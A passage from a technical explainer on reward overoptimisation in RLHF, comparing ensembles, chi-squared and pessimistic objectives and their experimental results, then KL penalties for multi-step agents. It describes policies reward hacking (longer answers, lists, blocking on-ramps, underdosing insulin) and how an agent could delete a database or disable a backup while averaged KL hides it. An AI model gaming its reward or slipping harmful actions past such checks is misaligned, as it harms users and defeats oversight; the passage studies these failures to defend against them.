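This is the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. It also solves the problem of scale, because $\beta$ is in the same units as the reward and doubles when the reward doubles. When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for changing the probabilities is so high that the opponent leaves them as they are, and the effective reward is the mean. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the penalty is negligible, so the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest score and the formula becomes the worst-case rule.

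The five-model ensemble above shows how the exact formula moves between the two extremes, and when the normal approximation breaks down.

| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | -3.0 |

At $\beta=0.5$, the approximation falls below the lowest of the five models' scores. No weighting of those scores could justify a value that low, as Hahami and colleagues point out for a similar ensemble. They still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to single low scores and five or ten models give little information about the finer shape of the distribution.

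Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of the KL penalty suggests averaging the likelihood $e^{r/\beta}$ over the uncertain reward instead of assuming an opponent. Hahami and colleagues show that, for a normally distributed reward with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this gives an effective reward of $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so uncertainty *raises* it. Because of the exponential, a chance of a very high reward adds more to the average than an equal chance of a very low one takes away. Conservatism therefore doesn't follow from the Bayesian view of RLHF, and developers have to add it because they expect the policy to search out errors in the reward.

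Hahami and colleagues also choose to use the same $\beta$ for the opponent and for the policy's KL penalty. They do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two coefficients play different roles. No theorem requires them to be equal, since the policy's coefficient controls how far the policy may move and the opponent's sets how wrong the reward could be.

### The three responses again

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had reference probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01 and learned rewards of 1, 2 and 6, but C's true reward was 0. Suppose the developers' uncertainty about each reward is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C. At $\beta=1$, the markdown is 0.125 for A and B and 4.5 for C, so the effective rewards are 0.875, 1.875 and 1.5.

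| Rewards used at $\beta=1$ | A | B | C | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rewards, no markdown | 23% | 27% | 50% | 0.78 |
| Standard deviations 0.5, 0.5 and 3 | 45% | 54% | 1% | 1.52 |
| Standard deviations 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 | 23% | 27% | 50% | 0.78 |

With the markdown, B becomes the most common response. The policy is only 0.12 nats from the reference, but its true reward is higher than a KL penalty alone achieves at any strength in this example (about 1.32). The markdown shifts the policy towards B instead of C, which a stronger KL penalty can't do because it only slows the movement towards C.

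Lowering $\beta$ now reduces C's share instead of raising it, because the markdown grows as the penalty shrinks. At $\beta=0.5$, C's share was 99% without a markdown and is below 0.001% with one, and the true reward rises to 1.76. This reversal depends on the shared coefficient. If the developers fixed $\lambda$ and kept lowering $\beta$, the policy would end up choosing whichever response had the highest marked-down reward.

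In the last row of the table, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate for C is too low. All three rewards fall by 0.125, and since only differences between rewards matter, the policy is the same as it would be without an ensemble. C stays ahead of B as long as C's estimated standard deviation is below about 1.2.

Ensemble members that share a pretrained model and a dataset may well agree on a mistake, such as rewarding length itself. Varying the seed reveals only the uncertainty that comes from the seed, and the total uncertainty about the reward may be much larger.

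When the high score is deserved, the markdown makes the policy worse. If C's true reward were 6, the policy's mean true reward would be 1.60 with the markdown, compared with 3.75 without it. The formula can't distinguish an overrated response from an excellent one that annotators never saw, so new comparisons are needed to tell them apart.

### Where the variance comes from

Even if the models share no mistakes, five are too few to estimate a variance well. If the scores are normally distributed, the typical error with $k$ models is $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$ of the true variance, or 71% when $k$ is 5. The markdown of 4.5 for C would then typically be off by about 3.2 in either direction, enough to change which response the policy prefers.

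An alternative is a Bayesian last layer, which keeps a distribution over the weights of the reward model's final layer and treats the rest of the network as fixed. It produces a mean and a variance in one pass, and these go directly into the normal formula. But it can't represent uncertainty about the features the network has learned, and a confusion between length and quality would be in those features.

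Hahami and colleagues also stress calibration, meaning that the stated uncertainty has to match the size of real errors. Ordinary preference labels make this harder because an annotator who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure produce the same label, so the model never learns which comparisons were close. Training on stated confidence with a suitable loss, such as the squared error between predicted and stated probabilities, keeps that information, and an AI judge can easily report its confidence. Developers who tune $\lambda$ by hand may be compensating for bad calibration without knowing it. If they use $1/(2\beta)$ instead, miscalibrated variances directly distort the reward. The derivation comes with no experiments, so it is unclear whether $1/(2\beta)$ works well in practice.

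### The chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues avoid estimating the uncertainty of each reward. They ask how far a reward model's accuracy on the reference policy's responses carries over to another policy. Let $e$ be the error in the learned reward and $\varepsilon$ its root-mean-square size under the reference. In the three-response example, $\varepsilon=\sqrt{0.01\times 6^2}=0.6$. Let $W$ be the average, over the policy's own responses, of how many times more likely the policy makes them:

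$$W(\pi)=E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Rewriting the policy's average error as a reweighted average over the reference, and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, gives

$$E_\pi|e|=E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|e|\right]\le\varepsilon\sqrt{W(\pi)}$$

The bound is tight. A policy that always chooses C has $W=100$, so the bound is $0.6\times 10=6$, exactly C's error.

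A penalty proportional to the KL divergence can't offset the possible error, which grows exponentially with the divergence. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability $q$ has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/q)$, but the error can be as large as $\varepsilon/\sqrt q$. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, the error can reach 6 for a one-in-a-hundred response and 600 for a one-in-a-million response, while the KL divergence only rises from 4.6 to 13.8 nats.

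The chi-squared divergence, $\tfrac12(W-1)$, grows with $W$ itself. Leaving out a constant, the penalty is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}W$, and for every policy

$$\varepsilon\sqrt W-\frac{\beta}{2}W\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

The left-hand side is largest at $\sqrt W=\varepsilon/\beta$ and falls beyond that. So however far the policy moves, the reward model's overestimate of its reward is at most the penalty plus a constant. The penalty therefore works as the margin $b$ in a lower confidence bound, up to that constant.

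The best policy under this penalty multiplies each reference probability by $(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta$, or by zero if that is negative, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The KL solution multiplies by an exponential of the reward instead. If the learned rewards lie within a range $R$, a response can become at most $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference with the chi-squared penalty, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ times with KL. For the three responses at $\beta=1$, these limits are 6 and 148.

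| $\beta$ | C's share, KL | C's share, chi-squared | True reward, KL | True reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 3% | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 10% | 0.02 | 1.59 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 19% | 0.00 | 1.63 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 42% | 0.00 | 1.16 |

Overoptimisation still happens under a weak chi-squared penalty, but it sets in much later and more gradually. The range of acceptable $\beta$ values is also wider, which helps developers because they can't see the true reward while tuning.

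Huang and colleagues make the same point with four actions and $n$ comparisons. The reference policy takes a safe action, worth 0.5, half the time. It takes each of two rare actions, one worth 1 and the other 0, with probability $1/(2n)$, and otherwise takes a fourth action, worth 0. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare action appears in the data, and then the fitted reward may well swap their values. No method could identify the good rare action from such data, but a sensible method should at least choose the safe action.

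With $n=1000$ and the rewards swapped, a KL-penalised policy's loss compared with always choosing the safe action is 0.03 at $\beta=0.14$, 0.28 at $\beta=0.07$ and 0.48 at $\beta=0.05$. Under a chi-squared penalty, the loss is at most 0.003 at all three settings. A lucky choice of $\beta$ would have kept the KL-penalised policy's loss small in this problem, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder problem in which no choice does.

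Their practical algorithm, $\chi$PO, changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization. DPO expresses the implied reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and $\chi$PO uses

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)$$

The first term comes from the chi-squared penalty and the second from a KL penalty. A pure chi-squared penalty can give a response zero probability, as it does to A in the table at $\beta=0.25$, which leaves that response's implied reward undefined. The KL term prevents this. The algorithm also clips differences in implied reward so that extreme ratios don't dominate.

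The guarantee for $\chi$PO depends only on how well the data cover the policy it competes with. But it assumes that annotators compared samples from the reference policy, and that the model can represent the policy that maximizes the true reward minus the combined chi-squared and KL penalty. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best $\beta$ depends on coverage that developers don't know in advance. The penalty in effect measures uncertainty by rarity under the reference policy, so it is too large for rare responses that the reward model scores accurately and too small for common ones that all the annotators misjudged.

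### Playing against the worst plausible reward

A third family of methods scores a policy using the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. Many reward functions predict the recorded comparisons about equally well, and they differ mostly on responses that nobody compared. A policy that does well under the worst of them can't depend on a score that the data don't support. Comparisons only determine differences between rewards, so subtracting a constant from every reward fits the data equally well and could make the worst case arbitrarily bad. These methods therefore measure the policy's reward relative to a baseline, often the reference policy.

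RPO, which Liu and others proposed in 2024, turns this contest into a simple loss. With $L(r)$ for how badly a reward predicts the comparisons and $\eta$ for the weight on it, the contest is

$$\max_\pi\min_r\left\{E_\pi[r]-E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\eta L(r)\right\}$$

Suppose that the order of the two players can be swapped. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then the closed-form KL solution, whose penalised reward is $\beta\log Z$. The same solution gives $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, so subtracting the baseline's reward cancels $\beta\log Z$. What remains, apart from a constant, is a single minimisation over policies:

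$$\eta L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)-\beta\,E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss. The second is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses. The second term replaces the opponent, so training needs neither a second model nor an estimate of uncertainty.

The imitation term also counters DPO's tendency to shift probability towards responses that don't appear in any comparison, because it directly rewards the model for keeping familiar responses likely.

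The swap is the weak step. Huang and colleagues point out that the guarantees for this loss need a convexity condition on the set of policies, which language models don't satisfy. They prove that without this condition the loss doesn't guarantee a good result under partial coverage, and it fails on their four-action problem.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, keep the reward model and make it pessimistic before any policy training starts. Their method, PET, solves

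$$\min_r\ \max_{\pi}\left\{E_\pi[r]-E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\right\}+w\,L(r)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over best-of-$n$ policies and $w$ sets how closely the reward has to fit the comparisons. Contests like this are usually unstable because both players keep changing. Restricting the policy to best-of-$n$ sampling avoids the problem. If the aim is a high score under $r$, no other reward model picks better samples than $r$ itself, so the inner maximum needs no training.

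PET starts from an ordinary reward model. At each step it draws $n$ responses to a prompt and compares the highest score among them with the score of a reference response. It then adjusts the reward model to narrow the gap while still predicting the annotators' choices. Lowering a score that is high only because annotators never compared similar responses barely raises the prediction loss, so PET can mark it down, but it can't do the same to a response they preferred without raising that loss. A policy can then train on the new reward, in principle without a KL penalty.

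The conference version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that the adjusted reward had little bias towards long responses. If all members of an ensemble shared that bias, their disagreement would not reveal it, so actively searching for overrated responses may find errors that measuring disagreement would miss.

However, the search usually misses rare exploits. Xu and colleagues used $n=64$, and best-of-64 sampling is only 3.2 nats from the policy that supplies the samples. An exploit with a probability of 1% appears in nearly half of such batches, but one with a probability of one in a million appears in about one batch in 16,000, so PET would rarely lower its score. The guarantee is also limited to comparisons between best-of-$n$ policies, so it doesn't cover a policy that trains freely on the finished reward and moves much further from the sampling policy.

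### Preferences that no score can express

Human preferences may not fit any single score, because people may prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$ and $y_3$ to $y_1$. Some methods therefore learn the probability $p(y,y')$ that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and look for a policy that does well against any opposing policy. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) found that simple pessimism backfires in this setting.

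In their example, everyone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and the data contain no comparison with $y_3$. The cautious policy gives $y_3$ half the time, although $y_1$ is the obvious choice. This is because it maximizes its worst-case chance of winning, assuming that the opposing policy can pick any response and that unknown preferences always go against the learner. If the learner picks $y_3$ with probability $q$ and $y_1$ otherwise, it wins with probability $q/2$ against $y_3$ and $(1-q)/2$ against $y_1$. The lower of these two probabilities is highest at $q=1/2$.

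Pessimism about scores doesn't have this problem, because an unfamiliar response gets a low score. With pairwise preferences, the opponent can play the unfamiliar response, so the learner has to put some probability on it too. Gupta and colleagues solve this by allowing the opponent only responses that the data cover well. The learner's worst result is then $(1-q)/2$, and the best choice is $q=0$. They prove that the resulting policy wins against every well-covered policy at least half the time, minus an error that depends on coverage and on how much the plausible preference functions disagree on the data.

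The P3O algorithm trains a policy and a preference model against each other. The policy learns to win comparisons against an average of its own past versions. The preference model learns to make the policy lose, but is penalized for changing its predictions on responses like those in the data. PRPO works the same way with a reward model in place of the preference model.

Both algorithms follow the theory only loosely. They maximise an upper bound on the intended objective, so raising the bound needn't raise the objective. A coefficient controls how strongly the opponent must resemble the data, and Gupta and colleagues set it to zero in their language-model experiments because the reference policy was already similar to the data. Those experiments therefore test the contest with the preference model more than the requirement to resemble the data, which solved the three-response example.

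### Ruling out unsupported tokens

The methods described so far can also change the scores of familiar responses. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) regard this as a flaw, and their method lowers only values outside the data. They model the probability of each next token in the responses used to train the reward model, and call a token *supported* if this probability is above zero given the text so far.

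They then change how the value of a token is computed. Normally, $Q(s,a)$, the value of adding token $a$ to text $s$, is the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The new rule is

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}r(s,a)+\gamma\,E_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')] & \text{if } a \text{ is supported}\\[2pt] r_{\min}/(1-\gamma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

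where $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, and $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ is the total from receiving the lowest possible reward forever. An unsupported token thus counts as the worst thing that could happen, whatever the reward model's score for the finished response. Tokens that tend to lead to unsupported ones also lose value, so the policy learns to stay away from the edge. For a policy that uses only supported tokens, the values are the same as under the ordinary rule, and training can search the whole supported region without a penalty for distance.

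Dai and colleagues checked whether support tracks the reward model's accuracy. They compared responses from various stages of training with responses from the initial model, using a gold reward model to judge which was better. When the responses contained only supported tokens, the learned reward model picked the better one 76% of the time, about as often as on its test set. When they contained unsupported tokens, its accuracy was 58%, not far above chance. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

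Support is therefore a useful but crude warning sign. The reward model still got about a quarter of the supported comparisons wrong, and the method does nothing about those errors. It also replaces a gradual measure of uncertainty with a yes-or-no test. Since a language model gives almost every token some probability, the test depends on a cut-off that the theory doesn't specify.

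## How well do conservative objectives work in practice?

In experiments, conservative objectives usually reduce overoptimisation, but they can miss mistakes that all the reward models share. None of the main experiments on policies used people to judge the final responses, so the results depend on the accuracy of the gold models and prompted language models used instead.

### Ensembles judged by a gold model

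Coste and colleagues tested their three ensemble rules in Gao and colleagues' setting, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the main experiments used five reward models of 44 million parameters each. Human annotators often disagree in about a quarter of cases, so Coste and colleagues also ran the experiments with a random 25% of the labels flipped.

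In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, reward model ensembles raised the final gold reward over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's lowest score, or subtracting the variance from its mean score, prevented overoptimisation with both kinds of labels, while using the mean alone prevented it only with clean labels.

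Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced the fall in gold reward but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty ($\beta=0.01$) stopped it with no noticeable loss of reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which significantly lowered the gold reward. This is good evidence for combining an ensemble with a KL penalty.

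With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble's five scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised the mean score, but by only about 20% when the objective also subtracted the variance. Maximising the mean moved the policy towards responses that the models disagreed about, and the variance penalty mostly prevented this.

The test was favourable to ensembles in one respect. The labels came from the gold model and some were then flipped at random, so they contained no consistent mistake for the reward models to learn. Human labellers may make consistent mistakes, such as favouring longer answers.

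### Mistakes that every model shares

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined which part of the pretraining data they saw. Fine-tuning each copy five times gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

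On familiar data, Reddit summaries, the largest reward models predicted human choices with similar accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 summaries more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed were more likely to overrate the same responses.

Two models judged the final responses: a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, and a prompted PaLM-2 model that had not seen that data. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, the T5 model scored the selected summary higher than the initial policy's summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when an ensemble with varied pretraining did.

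The cautious rules added little in these experiments. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, though subtracting the standard deviation did slightly better with the smaller reward models on summaries. The minimum was worse than the alternatives. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging out individual errors. Caution mattered more in Coste and colleagues' experiments, where the reward models were much smaller and a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

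Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point than best-of-n did, and overoptimisation returned. The larger reward model's scores fell during training with many of the single reward models and many of the ensembles whose members shared pretraining. When pretraining varied across members, the scores fell only for ensembles of the smallest reward models. Evaluation with PaLM-2 revealed more reward hacking than evaluation with the larger reward model, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models shares some of their errors.

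Ensembles with varied pretraining also failed in obvious ways. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the originals. A policy trained to write factually consistent summaries learned to keep them short and leave out numbers. The ensembles didn't prevent these changes because all their members rewarded them.

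### What disagreement can measure

A simple model shows why adding members doesn't solve this. Suppose reward model $i$ makes an error $s+u_i$, where $s$ is common to all $k$ models and the $u_i$ are independent of $s$ and of each other. Then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error}=\sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{k}\qquad\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\sigma_u^2$$

The error that the models share doesn't show up in their disagreement, and adding models to the ensemble doesn't reduce it. If each model's error has variance 1 and 80% of that variance is shared, the error of a five-model mean has a standard deviation of 0.92, but the models' disagreement gives an estimate of only 0.45. Using ten models instead of five lowers the actual standard deviation only to 0.91.

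Reward models with different pretraining share fewer errors, which makes their average more accurate and their disagreement more informative. But they still share a dataset and an architecture. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well where two responses are hard to rank, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can move a policy into those regions, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

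Reward models in an ensemble can also appear to disagree when they don't. Only differences between scores matter, so one model may score every response to a prompt 3 points higher than another. That gap would look like uncertainty and make the lowest score meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the scores centred near zero. Without this centring, an ensemble could look less useful than it is.

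### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Coste and colleagues recommend ensembles partly because fine-tuning several copies of a small model takes less compute than pretraining a larger one. Varying the pretraining removes that advantage. Even in an ordinary ensemble, each model has to score every response. Coste and colleagues found that using four models instead of three gave a noticeable gain, but adding a fifth gave little.

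Ensemble members can share most of the network to save computation. Each member can have only its own output layer, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can give each one a small set of extra weights throughout the shared model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of output layers. But both methods start from one pretrained model, so they lack the diversity from separate pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

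In 2024, Xiaoying Zhang and others proposed a different lightweight method that calculates a set of plausible rewards and trains the policy to do well under the worst of them. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such a set covers uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons, but not uncertainty about the features learned in pretraining.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compared four ways to estimate uncertainty with fairly little compute: ensembles of small output networks, LoRA ensembles, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to see how much its scores change. Each method gave an interval for every reward. A method did well if, when the intervals for two responses didn't overlap, the response the benchmark marked as better usually had the higher interval.

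*RewardUQ* found that no method of estimating uncertainty was consistently best across datasets and model sizes, and that the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that kept the main network frozen improved a lot when that network had been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. With a general-purpose starting model, LoRA ensembles and the dropout method did better. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. If this holds more widely, better reward models won't necessarily give better uncertainty estimates. The study didn't train any policies, so it can't show whether a higher-ranked estimate would prevent more reward hacking.

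### Can a pessimistic reward replace the KL penalty?

PET searches for overrated responses and lowers their scores before policy training, which is supposed to make the KL penalty unnecessary. Xu and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with policies and reward models of about 1 billion parameters. A prompted Qwen model with 32 billion parameters compared each summary with a human-written one. The initial policy won 25.6% of these comparisons.

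| Reward used by PPO | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward clearly prevented the collapse that occurred when PPO maximised the ordinary reward without a KL penalty. It did so even though the policy moved very far from its reference, well outside the range of best-of-64 policies that PET trains against. But its advantage over an ordinary reward with a KL penalty was only 0.6 percentage points. The result is much stronger evidence that PET can replace the penalty on this task than that PET improves the final policy.

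In best-of-n sampling, which has no explicit penalty to replace, PET raised the win rate by 2.6 to 9.8 points for $n$ from 16 to 128. Xu and colleagues also tried InferenceTimePessimism, a cautious form of best-of-n sampling, but could generate only 64 samples per prompt instead of the 8,192 its inventors used. It did badly, and they left it out of the comparison because the small sample probably understated its performance.

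Xu and colleagues also compared PET with two of the other pessimistic methods, $\chi$PO and RPO. On summaries, $\chi$PO won 39.2% of comparisons and RPO won 34.0%, while ordinary DPO won 38.8%. The theoretical guarantees of $\chi$PO and RPO brought little visible benefit here, although Xu and colleagues had to write their own version of $\chi$PO.

The second task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The language model that scored the tone had also produced the preference labels, so its score was the true reward for this task. PET reached 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO, 93.5% for RPO, 92.8% for $\chi$PO and 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty. PET's advantage is clearer on this task, but producing positive text is a much narrower goal than writing a good summary.

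### When the judge likes the exploit

Gupta and colleagues tested P3O, which trains the policy against a pessimistic preference model, and PRPO, which uses a pessimistic reward model instead. For summaries, they used a policy with 770 million parameters and scored it with 3-billion-parameter models. For helpful dialogue, all the models had 8 billion parameters. They compared both methods with DPO, REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient method) and Nash-EMA (which uses a preference model without pessimism), using a prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash model as the judge.

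The table gives the pessimistic methods' win rates against each opponent, using the best checkpoint of every method.

| Opponent | P3O, summaries | PRPO, summaries | P3O, dialogue | PRPO, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 60% | 69% | 62% |
| REINFORCE | 63% | 58% | 54% | 46% |
| Nash-EMA | 66% | 58% | 33% | 24% |

Both methods won consistently on summaries and kept them close to the length annotators had preferred, while the other methods produced much longer ones. REINFORCE lengthened its summaries even though it stayed closer to the reference policy than P3O or PRPO did. So a policy can exploit length while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays small, and another can improve while moving further away.

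The dialogue results are harder to interpret. Nash-EMA easily beat both pessimistic methods, but its answers were nearly 1.5 times as long as theirs and more than half were lists. REINFORCE formatted almost every answer as a list. When Gupta and colleagues asked the judge to value concision as well as helpfulness, P3O and PRPO did far better against Nash-EMA.

Nash-EMA may have learned to exploit a preference for long answers that the training model and the judge shared. Alternatively, longer answers may really have been more helpful, and the new instructions may have favoured the pessimistic methods. Human evaluation could help decide between these explanations, though people may also prefer long answers.

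### The price of caution

Too much caution makes a policy avoid good responses as well as bad ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. But Coste and colleagues found that a small KL penalty helped when they used ensembles with PPO. This suggests that the best amount of extra caution depends on how much the policy can still exploit the reward.

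Gupta and colleagues examined the same trade-off in a small simulation with three possible responses, one of which rarely appeared in the data. Their restricted form of pessimism did consistently well when the rare response was worse than the others. When the rare response was the best, a method without pessimism could learn to choose it from only a little data, so pessimism helped less. Developers don't know in advance which situation they are in.

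This makes the strength of the markdown hard to set. Coste and colleagues reported best-of-n results for $\lambda=0.5$ because it gave the highest gold reward, and chose the KL penalty for their main PPO comparison the same way. Gupta and colleagues used the judge's preferences to tune every method. Developers cannot tune against the true reward in practice, so they will probably get somewhat worse results than the published ones.

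The problem may be manageable for ensembles, because most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked well in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Developers can also train a few policies with different settings and pay people to compare the responses. This is expensive, but it requires far fewer judgements than scoring every response during training.

### Would new labels fix the shared errors?

In a 2022 test cited by *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving used an ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons to label next, and did no better than with comparisons chosen at random. This is discouraging for attempts to correct shared errors by collecting new labels where the ensemble is uncertain. The disagreement was only weakly related to the models' actual errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they had all started from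 the same language model, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' later results.

More diverse ensembles might therefore make this approach work better. Hahami and colleagues point to a method that sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model to judge. This can correct the reward model where the stronger model is more accurate, but it would never send cases where the reward model is confident but wrong.

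Labelling a random sample of the trained policy's own responses avoids this limitation because it doesn't depend on disagreement. The list-formatted answers are a good example. Lists were about equally common among the answers that annotators had preferred and rejected, so the high scores the reward models gave them didn't reflect any clear human preference. New comparisons between answers with and without lists could correct those scores. Simple statistics, such as the share of answers with lists or the average length, would also have revealed the change without new labels.

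New comparisons are less useful when the annotators are wrong, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Correcting the reward then requires giving the annotators better evidence, such as a second camera angle.

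## What changes when the policy takes many steps and uses tools?

Most of the experiments so far trained a language model to give a single response, which received a single score. An agent instead works in a loop. It writes text, calls a tool such as a command line or a search engine, reads the result and decides what to do next. Its actions and the observations it gets back form a *trajectory*, which can be very long. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on agent models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the sequences for reinforcement learning averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens.

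### KL divergence over a trajectory

Let $h_t$ be everything that happened before the agent's action at step $t$. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each observation. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy took it, so its probabilities cancel when we compare two policies. Taking the logarithm turns the rest of the product into a sum:

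$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_t E_{h_t\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

Training code often uses the chain rule for KL divergence directly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes applying the KL penalty at every token, while the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end.

Suppose that at one point in a trajectory of 20,000 tokens, the agent could take a harmful action, such as deleting a customer database. The reference takes it with probability 0.0001 and the trained policy with probability 0.5, and the two are otherwise identical. The divergence is

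$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.0001}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9999}\approx 3.9\text{ nats}$$

The agent now deletes the database half the time, yet the KL divergence averaged over the trajectory is only 0.0002 nats per token, which looks like almost no change.

A harmless change can produce a much larger total divergence than the harmful action. If the policy chooses between two equally good wordings at every token, and shifts from 50–50 to 52–48, the divergence is 0.0008 nats per token and 16 nats overall, both about four times higher than for the harmful action. Recording the largest divergence at any single step would distinguish the two cases, because the harmful action accounts for nearly 4 nats at one step.

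Averaging can weaken the penalty as well as hide the change. A developer who subtracted the average divergence from a trajectory's reward would in effect divide $\beta$ by 20,000. This doesn't happen if the reward term is averaged too. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for catalytic materials, averages both terms over the length of the response, so the balance between them stays the same. (Its printed loss has a different problem. It adds the $k_1$ estimator directly, which on average provides almost no penalty.)

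### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

A policy can also reach unusual states without a large change at any single step. For example, a quantity might go up or down by one unit at each step, with equal probability under the reference policy. If the trained policy makes it go down 55% of the time, the divergence is 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the quantity is on average 100 units lower, more than three standard deviations from its average under the reference. The total divergence is only 5 nats, less than a third of the total for the harmless rewording.

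*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports this kind of drift in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured the patients' health, but the proxy reward put more weight on the cost of insulin. One policy was slightly more likely than the reference policy to give a little less insulin. Its action probabilities stayed close to the reference's, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

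Tools make such effects easier to produce because one command can change every state that follows. For example, an agent may switch off a backup and then behave normally for the rest of the trajectory, in which case its later actions add nothing to the divergence.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising a policy for departing from the reference policy in the states it reaches as well as in its actions. They consider a proxy reward reasonable if it has a positive correlation, $\rho$, with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and they call this a *correlated proxy*. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

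In their traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers, and the true reward is higher when journeys are shorter. Average speed is a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in ordinary driving. A policy trained on average speed learns to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving freely but leaves the cars on the ramps at a standstill. The definition covers this case, but it is narrower than the usual meaning of reward hacking because it excludes an agent that cheats on some tasks and still beats the reference overall.

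The *occupancy measure* records how often a policy visits each state $s$ and takes each action $a$ there:

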